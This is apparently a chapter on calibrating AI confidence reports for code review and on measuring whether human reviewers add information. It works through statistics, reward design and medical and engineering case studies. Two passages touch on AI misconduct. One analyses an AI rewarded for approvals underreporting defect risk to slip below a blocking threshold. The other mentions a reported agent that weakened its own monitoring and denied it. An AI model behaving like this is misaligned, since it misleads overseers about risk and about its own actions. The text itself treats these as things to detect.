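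The results are much worse for coding agents, which are closest to the billing example. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models each judge whether its own patches solved 100 software tasks. All three greatly overestimated their success. These models are now several generations old, but *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 agents were also overconfident on five benchmarks, with ECEs from 0.24 to 0.66.

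| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Share correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a text's author | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15% | 17% | *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* |
| Naming a text's author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 11% | *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* |
| Naming a text's author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% | *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* |
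| Financial documents, answers stated at 90% or more | Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 89% | Sánchez |
| Financial documents, answers stated at 90% or more | GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 81% | Sánchez |
| Judging code patches | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Judging code patches | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | Kaddour and colleagues |

A company can correct steady overconfidence by fitting a curve from stated to observed rates. Kaddour and colleagues found that this cut GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction doesn't improve the ranking, though, and this model's AUROC was only 0.58, so the corrected numbers would still separate good patches from bad ones poorly. Prompting a model to look for bugs before it gives an estimate may improve the ranking. One model prompted to judge a patch gave it an 85% chance of being correct. When prompted to find problems, it found that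 a later step would drop the new field and gave 25%, and the patch did fail. Across all tasks, the bug-finding prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64, though with 100 tasks that could be luck.

### Agreement between repeated answers

A company can estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree, rather than asking the model how sure it is. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The proposed explanation is that if a model gave 70% of its probability to answers that were right 60% of the time, a simple adjustment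 would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such adjustments.

Commercial models have had further training and usually reason before answering, and the study found that either can break this calibration. So agreement needs checking against outcomes as much as stated confidence does.

Combining the AI's stated confidence with the agreement among its repeated answers may work best. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three mid-sized open models in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. On mathematics, stated confidence averaged over eight attempts gave an AUROC of 0.81, and agreement among eight attempts gave 0.79. Averaging the two signals gave 0.84 with only two attempts. AUROC measures how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, so a company would still have to turn the combined score into a calibrated probability.

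Neither signal reveals an error that the model makes every time. If an AI misreads the same line of billing code in all 50 attempts, its answers will agree perfectly. In Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations gave the same label on 191 of about 1,200 questions where human coders had chosen a different one. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that stated confidence follows how firmly a model has settled on an answer more closely than whether the answer is right, and that this also holds for reasoning models.

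### What reinforcement learning does to calibration

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a lucky guess then scores as high as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance scores no higher than a mistake. The model therefore learns to guess and has no incentive to say how sure it is.

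Their remedy is to have the model state a confidence q and subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

Damani and colleagues tried this on a small model. On the question-answering task used for training, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward, with almost the same accuracy. On six unfamiliar benchmarks, the original model's average ECE was 0.40. Ordinary training raised it to 0.46, and the new reward lowered it to 0.21. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large, so this training doesn't remove the need to check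 the model on the company's own cases.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising a model by the absolute difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, without squaring it. This would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence. With a 70% chance of being right, it would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

Other recent methods extend the same idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a model when agreement between its answers tracks whether they are correct, and uses no stated numbers.

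### When good average calibration misleads

Calibration measured under one set of conditions may not carry over to another. Sánchez gave the models the same questions twice, once with only the relevant documents and once with the full folder. With only the relevant documents, 95% of the answers that Claude Fable 5 gave with at least 90% confidence were right, which matches the 94.5% confidence it stated for them on average. With the full folder, it stated about the same confidence, but only 89% were right. There were fewer than 100 such answers in each condition, so chance could explain some of the drop. A company that tests its AI on small, tidy changes could similarly overestimate how reliable the AI's stated confidence is on large, messy ones.

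Selecting cases by their reported risk can also make calibrated reports miscalibrated. Suppose half of all programming tasks are easy, with a 2% chance of a defect however the AI writes the code, and half are hard, with an 18% chance. The AI judges the difficulty correctly on three drafts out of four. It reports a 6% chance of a defect when a draft looks easy and 14% when it looks hard, and both numbers are calibrated over all drafts. If the AI writes ten drafts for each task and submits the one with the lowest reported chance, almost every hard task will produce at least one draft that looks easy. Nearly all submissions will then carry a report of 6%, but almost 10% of these will be defective. The company therefore has to check calibration on the drafts that the AI submits.

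This kind of selection may explain part of Khaitan and colleagues' result. The model chose only problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

An AI rewarded for approvals has an incentive to misreport. Suppose its training combines the Brier penalty with a bonus whenever a change goes live, and it has access to the company's rule of blocking any change with a reported defect risk above 17%. If a change has a 25% chance of a defect, reporting 16% instead of 25% raises the expected Brier penalty by only (0.25 − 0.16)² = 0.0081, so any larger bonus makes underreporting more rewarding. If few changes are near the threshold, this will hardly affect the company's ECE. A better warning sign is a cluster of changes with reported risks just below 17% and an actual defect rate above 17%.

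Such a bonus can arise unintentionally. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that training on human ratings can lead models to shift their confidence towards what the user already believes. The company can keep approval out of the reward and collect the AI's report before the AI learns the threshold. It can also ask a different model for the estimate, although Kaddour and colleagues found that models were overconfident about other models' patches as well as their own. A model's account of its own conduct needs a separate check, because in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the monitoring of its own behaviour and then falsely denied it.

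### Calibration that a reviewer can use

Even a perfectly calibrated report can leave the reviewer without a sensible way to use it. If a rational engineer would block a change at a given reported risk and level of personal worry, they should also block it if either were higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that in some situations every rule meeting this condition is worse than the best possible rule, even though the AI is calibrated and the reviewer's own confidence is informative.

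Here is an example with 2,000 changes and the usual threshold of 17%:

| Report | Engineer | Changes | Defective | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | calm | 800 | 40 (5%) | release |
| 10% | worried | 200 | 60 (30%) | block |
| 20% | calm | 500 | 130 (26%) | block |
| 20% | worried | 500 | 70 (14%) | release |

Both reports are calibrated. The engineer's worry is also informative, since 19% of the changes that worry the engineer are defective, compared with 13% of the others. This pattern could arise if the engineer worries about low-risk changes because of outside news, but about high-risk ones only because the code is long and ugly. The short changes in the 20% band look harmless to the engineer, but the AI has found that they often break something.

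Under the best policy, a worried engineer blocks changes with a report of 10% and releases those with a report of 20%. Nobody who treats a higher report as a stronger reason to block would do that. The best rule such a person could follow is to block everything except the changes with a report of 10% that leave the engineer calm. With the figures from the billing example, this rule prevents 360 units of harm, compared with 440 for the best policy.

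Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore require *human alignment* as well as calibration. If either the AI's report or the reviewer's own estimate rises and the other does not fall, the chance of a defect must not fall by more than a small tolerance. They prove that some sensible rule is then optimal or nearly so. They also compared four tasks with real human decisions, and people seemed to decide better where the AI's confidence was more aligned. Because the tasks differed in other ways too, this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the alignment.

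One way to achieve alignment is to multicalibrate the AI against the reviewer's confidence. In the example, the engineer would record a blind verdict, and the AI would use it to report 5%, 30%, 26% or 14%. A second verdict after seeing that report would be redundant unless the engineer had learned something new. Alignment alone is a weaker condition, since it only requires the risks to be in the right order.

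### Whether a team stays calibrated

A company might instead let software merge the AI's report with the reviewer's verdict. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the merged probability can remain calibrated for the groups that the AI distinguishes, but generally not for those that the reviewer distinguishes. The software receives only "approve" or "block", and an approval could mean that the reviewer puts the risk at 2% or at 15%. In a simulation, the merged probability had an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero across the AI's groups. Across the reviewer's groups, the ECE was 0.09 when the AI and the reviewer had overlapping information and 0.14 when their information was independent.

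One common method multiplies the AI's odds by the human's overall likelihood ratio, which assumes the two judgments are independent once the outcome is known. If the AI and the human read the same code, this method counts the same evidence twice and can raise the probability after a block, even if the block gave the company no new information.

A better-calibrated AI can make a human-AI team less accurate. When Nalisnick and colleagues merged an image classifier's predictions with human labels of the same images, the most accurate team used a version of the classifier with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.22. At least three better-calibrated versions produced less accurate teams. The best-calibrated AI did produce the best team in a test on skin lesions, where the AI saw the image and a simulated human saw only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion.

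If the software instead assigns each case to either the AI or the human, the prediction is as well calibrated as whoever makes it. But the software then has to determine which of them is better on that case, and it can't fully do so when the human relies on information it doesn't have. For example, its data doesn't include the fact that the engineer reviewing this change has heard about Friday's switch-off.

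## Measuring what the reviewer adds

A company can test whether what engineers learn in casual conversation makes their verdicts informative, even though it can't observe that knowledge directly. It needs three records for each change: the AI's report, the engineer's blind verdict, and whether the change later turned out to be defective. The changes should be a random sample of normal work. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise calls for independent human and AI decisions on representative cases.

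Breast cancer screening can supply all three records. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI gave it a risk score. The radiologists saw the AI's results only after their readings, when they met to decide which women needed further tests. The outcome came from a biopsy or from routine follow-up after two years.

### Why the verdict has to be blind

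An engineer who has already seen the report gives a verdict that mixes the AI's estimate with their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this in pathologists, who made one estimate on their own and another with an AI's suggestion. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, whether or not this made them more accurate. If an engineer with a private estimate of 20% moved halfway to a report of 10%, they would end up at 15%, which is below the 17% threshold, and approve the change without the log recording their doubt.

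*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found that radiologists flagged 59% of 758 examinations when they read them without AI and 46% when they read them with it. With the AI, they raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the cancers (22% instead of 16%). The assisted verdicts alone don't show what the radiologists would have noticed by themselves.

The same study shows why the cases should come from normal work. Radiologists had flagged only 34% of these examinations in ordinary screening. The study's radiologists, who knew the examinations came from a set in which half showed cancer, flagged far more of them even without AI. Differences in procedure may explain part of the gap, but a test batch full of defects could make engineers more suspicious than usual.

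Verdicts given after the report measure what the company gets from review as it currently works, so it's worth recording a verdict both before and after the reviewer sees the report. In the deepfake experiment that Guo and colleagues analysed, people stated how likely a video was to be fake, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer.

Engineers also shouldn't see the AI's explanation before giving the blind verdict. If the AI writes that it couldn't check one of the interfaces, an engineer may flag the change for that reason alone. Flagged changes could then be defective more often than the report implies, and the engineer would get credit for a doubt that came from the AI.

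### A table for each confidence band

The easiest method is to compare the defect rates of flagged and approved changes within one confidence band. In the 10% band, these rates were 40% and 4.7% for reviewer A, and both were 10% for reviewer B.

To put a number on the difference, the company can calculate how much uncertainty a verdict removes. The standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, in bits, is

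uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a change with a 10% chance of a defect has 0.469. If A flags the change, the chance of a defect rises to 40% and the uncertainty rises to 0.971 bits. If A approves it, the uncertainty falls to 0.274 bits. A flags 15% of changes and approves 85%, so the average uncertainty after A's verdict is 0.15 × 0.971 + 0.85 × 0.274 = 0.378 bits. A's verdict therefore removes about 0.09 bits per case, roughly a fifth of the uncertainty that the report leaves, while B's verdict removes none.

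The comparison has to be made among changes whose reports fall in the same band. Suppose B also reviews 1,000 changes with a report of 50%, and flags 60% of the defective ones and 60% of the sound ones.

| Report | B's verdict | Changes | Defective | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | flagged | 150 | 15 | 10% |
| 10% | approved | 850 | 85 | 10% |
| 50% | flagged | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| 50% | approved | 400 | 200 | 50% |
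| Both bands | flagged | 750 | 315 | 42% |
| Both bands | approved | 1,250 | 285 | 22.8% |

B adds nothing in either band, but the pooled figures make B look useful because B flags more of the changes that the AI rates as risky. Any measure that ignores the AI's report, such as B's overall accuracy, has the same flaw.

A wide band can cause the same error on a smaller scale. Suppose a band combines 500 changes reported at 5% with 500 reported at 15%, and an engineer flags 10% of the safer group and 30% of the riskier one but can't tell defective changes from sound ones within either group. Then 12.5% of the flagged changes will be defective, compared with 9.4% of the approved ones. Narrower bands reduce this problem, and a statistical model that includes the exact report can avoid bands.

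### Swapping verdicts between matched cases

*Auditing for Human Expertise*, whose model of two doctors appeared earlier, also provides a test for whether verdicts like A's could be luck. Alur and colleagues call it ExpertTest, and it works as follows:

1. Sort the cases into pairs that have the same inputs, or inputs as similar as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin, and if it lands heads, swap the expert's two verdicts.
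3. Calculate the loss on the altered data, for example the number of wrong verdicts.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000.
5. Find the share of altered datasets that have a lower loss than the real one, breaking ties at random. This share is approximately the p-value, the probability that an expert with nothing to add would do this well by chance.

If the expert's verdicts contain no information beyond the inputs, swapping them between matched cases should not consistently make them worse. If swapping nearly always makes them worse, the expert was telling apart cases that the inputs don't distinguish.

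When the only verdicts are "flag" and "approve", most swaps have no effect. A swap matters only if one change in the pair is defective and the other sound, and the engineer flagged just one of them. It then adds one missed defect and one false alarm if the engineer flagged the defective change, or removes one of each if the engineer flagged the sound one. Both error counts always change by the same amount, so the test gives the same result however the company weighs them.

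The company could randomly form 500 pairs of changes from the 10% band, so that the changes in each pair are matched on the AI's report, and then swap the reviewer's decisions within each pair. For reviewer A, about 49 swaps would increase the number of errors and about 4 would reduce it. For reviewer B, about 11 would increase it and about 11 would reduce it. Reviewer C approves everything, so no swap would change the number of errors, regardless of what C knows.

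Alur and colleagues applied the test to physicians' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. They counted admission as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to the hospital with bleeding within 30 days of discharge.

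The physicians admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes, so they were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But swapping the physicians' decisions within each of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. If the physicians had nothing to add, each of those 44 swaps would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split this lopsided would happen about once in 18 billion tries. Copying the score could not have produced this split, since both patients in a pair had the same score.

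Like the first doctor in the two-doctor model, the physicians added information despite being less accurate. The accuracy figures were also a little unfair to the physicians, who were cautious on purpose. They sent home about 1% of the patients who needed hospital care, whereas the score rule would have sent home 27%. Alur and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include these drugs, but a doctor can ask the patient about them.

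The meaning of the result depends on what the pairs are matched on. Because the pairs had the same nine inputs, no algorithm that uses only those inputs could fully replace the physicians' judgment. Alur and colleagues also matched patients on the score alone, and found 36 swaps that made the decisions worse and 3 that made them better. This shows that the physicians add to that score, but a better algorithm might have extracted the same information from the nine inputs. A company with a coding agent will usually have to match on the report, since hardly any two changes come with the same files. If its engineers pass the test, they add something to the current AI's report, though a better model given the same files might make their verdicts redundant.

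A tiny p-value also doesn't mean that the reviewer adds much. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the same patients into seven groups that simple algorithms could not usefully divide further. Within most groups, the physicians' decisions still helped to predict the outcome. But on 724 patients held back for testing, adding those decisions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. The physicians almost certainly knew something the algorithms didn't, but it's much less certain that this knowledge usefully improved predictions across all patients.

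### What the verdict is worth

A company deciding whether to pay for review needs the size of the benefit. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define what they call complementary information value. Applied to review, it is

value of the verdict = best expected payoff with report and verdict − best expected payoff with report alone

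"Best" here means the payoff of someone who knows how often each combination of report and verdict leads to a defect and always chooses the better action.

Suppose a missed defect is a loss of 10 units and a wrongly blocked change is a loss of 2, which gives the usual threshold of 17% for blocking a change. If the AI reports a 10% chance of a defect and there is no reviewer's verdict, the best policy is to release every change with that report.

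| Policy for 1,000 changes with a report of 10% | Missed defects | Sound changes blocked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Block what A flags | 40 | 90 | 580 |
| Block what B flags | 85 | 135 | 1,120 |

A's verdicts reduce the loss by 420 units, or 0.42 per change. If the only purpose of review is to make better release decisions, the company should pay A at most 0.42 units to review a change in this band. B's verdicts are worth nothing, because someone who knew B's record would ignore them. If the company followed them anyway, its loss would increase by 120 units.

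The value of a review can look very different when measured in bits and in payoffs. Suppose A also reviews 1,000 changes with a report of 50%, and again flags 60% of the defective ones and 10% of the sound ones. A's verdict removes 0.21 bits of uncertainty per case, more than twice as much as before. But 31% of the changes A approves are defective, so the company should block those too. It would have blocked all 1,000 without A, so the verdicts add nothing to this decision. They would become valuable again if missed defects did less harm, or if the company could use them to decide which changes to repair first.

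Real data rarely contains many cases with the same report and verdict, especially if the verdict is a written comment. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the value by fitting two models, one that predicts the outcome from both the report and the verdict and one that uses the report alone. For each case, they choose the best action according to each model and score both actions against the actual outcome. They then average the difference in scores across cases. They warn that the models need testing on cases outside the fitting data, because a flexible model can fit noise. The models' calibration also needs checking, since the method treats their predictions as true probabilities.

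Guo and colleagues used this method on chest X-rays, with radiologists' written reports as the verdicts and five image models as the AIs. The outcome came from two blood tests, so it didn't depend on another radiologist's opinion of the same image. For all five models, the model and the reports each provided information about the outcome that the other didn't.

The results for deepfake detection were less encouraging. Guo and colleagues calculated how much someone could gain by making the best use of the human judgments, the AI's predictions, and seven features of each video, such as a flickering face. The AI's predictions alone provided about 65% of this gain, and people's unaided judgments about 15%. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their revised judgments provided only about 30%. A company that kept only the revised judgments would lose more than half of the gain available from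 the AI's predictions alone.

The 15% measures the value of the human judgments on their own, not how much they add to the AI's predictions. Amin and colleagues point out that the marginal value of information can be smaller or larger than its standalone value. It's smaller when the two sources overlap and larger when each makes the other more useful, as in the example of cents and dollars. A reviewer's value therefore depends on which AI they're paired with, and the company should measure it again when it changes the model.

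A high complementary value also doesn't guarantee that people will benefit from it, because the formula gives the gain from ideal use and the actual gain can be much smaller. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices with one of two AIs that were about equally accurate. One of the AIs used two features that the participants couldn't interpret, so its predictions could add nearly twice as much to human judgment, measured by squared error. But that AI reduced people's percentage error by 6.2 points, and the other reduced it by 6.0.

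### When nobody sees the outcome

All these methods need outcomes, and blocked changes have no observed outcomes. Suppose the company blocks everything that A flags. It then learns that 40 of the 850 approved changes were defective, but any number of the 150 blocked changes could be defective too. So the defect rate for the whole band could be anything from 4% to 19%.

If the company already knows that the report is calibrated, it can infer how many defects were among the flagged changes. A band of 1,000 changes at 10% should contain about 100 defects, and 40 of them were among the approved changes, so about 60 must be among the flagged ones. This inference requires independent evidence of calibration, because the approved changes would look the same if A had flagged changes at random and the AI had overstated a true risk of 4.7%.

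Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers, such as judges, who see more than the recorded data. It can derive only a range of possible results for this case unless it assumes that, among cases with the same recorded information, whether an outcome is observed is unrelated to what the outcome is. That assumption fails for any engineer who blocks changes because of private evidence, so the company can't rely on it to find out whether an engineer has such evidence.

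The company can also solve this problem with the random sample of blocked changes that it runs in a test environment to check calibration. Testing 30 of the 150 changes that A flagged should reveal about 12 defects if A is as good as the table suggests, and about 3 if A adds nothing. Finding 12 would put the true share of defective changes between roughly 25% and 58%, well above the 10% expected if A adds nothing.

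In medicine, the same problem is called *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients receive the definitive test. The mammography study described above is somewhat exposed to this bias because it treated a case as negative if nobody recommended further work-up. A cancer that both the radiologists and the AI missed could therefore be counted as a correct negative.

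Sometimes no later test is possible. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment decisions make it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It separates these patients from those with known outcomes and compares the predictions for them with experts' guesses. This is better than leaving them out, but another expert's guess is much weaker evidence than an outcome.

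### When the verdict changes the outcome

A flag can also look wrong because it led to a repair. Suppose the company sends flagged changes back to their authors instead of blocking them permanently. The authors repair 53 of the 60 defects that A catches, and all the changes then go live. Only 7 of the 150 flagged changes fail, which is 4.7%, the same rate as among the changes A approved. A table of these failures would make A's verdict look redundant, although A prevented more than half of the defects. The company can avoid this mistake by saving and testing the version of each change that the engineer reviewed.

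ExpertTest assumes that the reviewer's verdict doesn't affect the outcome. The emergency-room study came reasonably close to meeting this assumption, because the emergency physician decided on admission but a specialist usually decided whether a patient needed urgent treatment. The hospitals could also see whether discharged patients came back, but only if they returned to the same hospital system.

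Some experts' whole job is to change the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied academic advisors at Georgia State University who used an algorithm that flagged at-risk students. They examined whether the advisors used information the algorithm didn't have, such as a student's money troubles. They count an action as expert only if it helps the student, the advisor chose it because of such information, and it helps more because the advisor targeted it this way.

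Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of student data, actions and outcomes are not enough to establish whether advisors have expertise. They construct two situations, one with expertise and one without, that produce identical data. If students who receive extra help do worse than similar students who don't, the help may be harmful, or the advisors may have correctly picked out the students in trouble. Even the weaker claim that a real expert's actions will correlate with outcomes requires assuming that opposing effects don't cancel out. In the example of the 53 repaired defects, these effects cancel almost exactly.

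The advisors had logged the actions they took in 5,269 meetings. Using an adapted version of ExpertTest, Schechtman and colleagues found five types of action that correlated with later results after accounting for what the algorithm could have known. These types made up about two thirds of the advisors' actions. The correlation alone couldn't show expertise, so the researchers also read the advisors' notes, which mentioned personal circumstances, career plans and finances. A company could similarly ask engineers to write down why they flagged a change, then check reasons such as "The provider is switching this interface off on Friday."

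### When other reviewers supply the answer

Some outputs, such as a summary or a research paper, have no natural outcome like a crash, so companies often treat the opinion of other reviewers as the right answer. The most obvious mistake is to include the reviewer's own opinion in it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), which combines AI and human assessments of papers, checks for this by comparing each review with the average score from the other reviewers:

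average of the others = (n × overall average − own score) / (n − 1)

If three reviewers' scores average 6 and one of them gave a 9, the other two averaged 4.5. Comparing the 9 with 6 instead of 4.5 would understate how far that reviewer was from the other two.

This removes the reviewer's own score but not the habits that reviewers share. Suppose the engineer who distrusts tax code has colleagues who share that distrust, and those colleagues decide what counts as a defect. The engineer's flags will then appear to add information when they actually predict the colleagues' opinion. Measuring against outages and wrong charges avoids this problem, as does using blood tests in the chest X-ray study.

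### Rating individual reviewers

A company that measures only a team's average can overlook a member whose flags are useful. If ten engineers each review 1,000 changes with a report of 10%, and one is as good as A while the other nine are like B, together they flag 1,500 changes, of which 195 (13%) are defective. That's below the 17% threshold, so the company would ignore every flag and lose the 420 units that the best engineer could save.

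Rating a good engineer takes fewer cases than rating a weak one. With 100 changes from the band, A would typically flag 15, of which 6 are defective, and approve 85, of which 4 are defective. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. A weaker engineer might flag 15% of sound changes and 22.5% of defective ones, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 95% level, the company would need about 220 defects, or 2,200 changes in the band. Weak results from a small sample therefore don't show that an engineer is redundant. With only 100 pairs of patients, where 5 swaps made their decisions worse and 1 made them better, even the emergency-room physicians would not have passed at that level.

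Dividing the data further makes the problem worse. When Alur and colleagues grouped patients who were identical on all nine inputs, they got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. To guard against lucky results, they held each group to a test 669 times as strict as usual. They could tell that the physicians added information on average, but not for which patients. A company that tests many engineers should recheck the best results on new cases, as with calibration in subgroups.

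In November, Sinha and Pandey (2026) proposed in *Knowing What You Know* that a reviewer's value depends on correcting the model when, and only when, it is wrong. They analysed 541,621 reviews in which 483 bookkeepers checked an AI's classification of financial transactions. The bookkeepers accepted the classification unchanged 71% of the time. Sinha and Pandey counted a correction as right if no other reviewer later overturned it.

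The researchers scored each reviewer on working at a steady pace, rarely revising earlier decisions and behaving consistently, which might seem like signs of expertise. Yet 69% of corrections by high-scoring reviewers survived, compared with 99% of those by low-scoring reviewers. The survival rate was also about the same in a reviewer's first week as after four months. So a company can't identify its best reviewers from their working style or seniority and has to look at outcomes.

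A more striking comparison in the paper deserves less weight. Sinha and Pandey divide the reviewers who rarely revised their decisions into experts, whose corrections survived 99.2% of the time, and an overconfident group, whose corrections survived 5.2% of the time. But they formed these groups by survival rate, with a cutoff at 85%, so a large gap was inevitable. At least 98.5% of corrections survived at every level of experience, so the overconfident group can have made only a small share of them, and some of its members may have made just a few. Sinha and Pandey both work for the accounting software company Docyt, and only other reviewers judged the corrections.

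Survival also shows only whether a reviewer's corrections were right, not how many errors the reviewer missed, so someone who made one obvious correction a month would score 100%. A high cutoff such as 85% is the wrong standard when missing an error costs much more than a false alarm. Only 40% of reviewer A's flags are right, yet acting on them cuts the company's loss by 42%.

The proposal needs adjusting when the AI reports a probability, because a report of a 10% chance of a defect isn't wrong just because the change turns out to be defective. Within a confidence band, the company can take the percentage of defective changes that an engineer flags and subtract the percentage of sound changes that the engineer flags. Engineer A scores 60% − 10%, or 50 points, and Engineer B scores 15% − 15%, or zero. An engineer who flagged every defective change and no sound one would score 100, and flagging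 more changes at random would not raise anyone's score. The company can use the costs of the two kinds of error to work out whether a positive score is worth paying for.

Measuring what a reviewer adds requires each engineer's own verdict, recorded before any discussion or vote. In the accounting system, the AI learned from the majority view of everyone who had handled a recurring type of transaction, so removing one reviewer rarely changed what it learned. Sinha and Pandey's estimate of each reviewer's effect on the AI correlated with how much work the reviewer had done but not with any measure of quality. If three engineers vote on each change, the company should score each engineer's blind verdict, not the result of the vote.

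## Detecting rubber-stamping and other reasons why review does not help

A company might compare a year of reviewed decisions with the decisions it would have made from the AI's reports alone, and find that the reviewed ones were no better. Many researchers have had similar results. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone (recounted in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, *Confirmation Bias*, 2026). Teams tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to gain when creating content. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall gain or loss. Later experiments also found no average gain for radiologists reading X-rays or for people answering hard legal and medical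 questions, and they give a better idea of why.

As with the single billing change, the engineers may be right to agree with the AI because they have nothing useful to add. Or they may be approving without looking, or using good evidence badly.

Blind verdicts help distinguish these causes. Reviewer A's blind flags caught 60 of the 100 defects among changes with a report of 10%, and reduced the company's loss by 420 units. If A flags only 6 defective and 9 sound changes after seeing the report, the loss falls by 42 units. A has useful evidence but loses nine tenths of its value between the blind verdict and the final one. Reviewer B's blind verdicts had no value, so no value is lost when B defers to the AI. But an engineer who doesn't read the code even for the blind verdict will have a record like B's, so the company also needs tests for lack of effort.

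### When copying the AI is rational

An engineer who approves a change without reading it may be using their time well. Suppose the AI reports a 1% risk that a change is defective, and the company blocks changes only when the risk is above 17%. A reviewer's flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 20 to change the decision. Reviewer A's flags are six times as common among defective changes as among sound ones, so a flag from A would raise the risk to only about 6%. A has no reason to take a quick look at the change, because A should approve it whatever the look reveals.

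A longer search might find something conclusive, but it takes time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much searching is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes it costs if it gets through. In the first minute of a steady search, the reviewer finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. Searching therefore pays only if

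q > κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the limit is about 0.85%. Below that error rate, checking takes more time than it saves. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time is about 12 minutes, which leaves an undetected error in 0.85% of drafts.

Copying stops being rational when the reviewer is wrong about the error rate. If the true rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%, they will check for less than a minute and let an error through in 8.5% of drafts. They save about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but lose 45 minutes to the extra errors, a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

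Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The experiment had no human reviewers, but it shows that a false belief about accuracy is enough to produce what looks like careless review. A reviewer with that false belief needs to see the AI's actual record.

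Someone also has to keep that record up to date. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 fully checked drafts without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.85%. If every engineer sensibly copies the AI, nobody does those checks or notices when a new model is worse.

Rational copying also makes approvals uninformative to other people. Suppose two engineers separately review a change with a reported 5% chance of being defective. Both are worried, and this kind of worry is three times as common with defective changes as with sound ones. Each engineer alone updates the odds of a defect from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14%, and approves. If they had shared their worries, and the worries were independent given the outcome, the odds would have been 9:19, or 32%, and they should have blocked the change, but the log contains only their two approvals.

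Economists call a closely related pattern an *information cascade*. People decide one after another, seeing what earlier people chose but not what they knew. Once the earlier choices outweigh any one person's evidence, everyone copies them, and further choices add no information. In AI review, the AI's report alone can start the cascade. If an engineer would approve a change whatever they noticed, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. Ten such approvals leave the chance of a defect at 5%, although a release manager might count them as ten checks.

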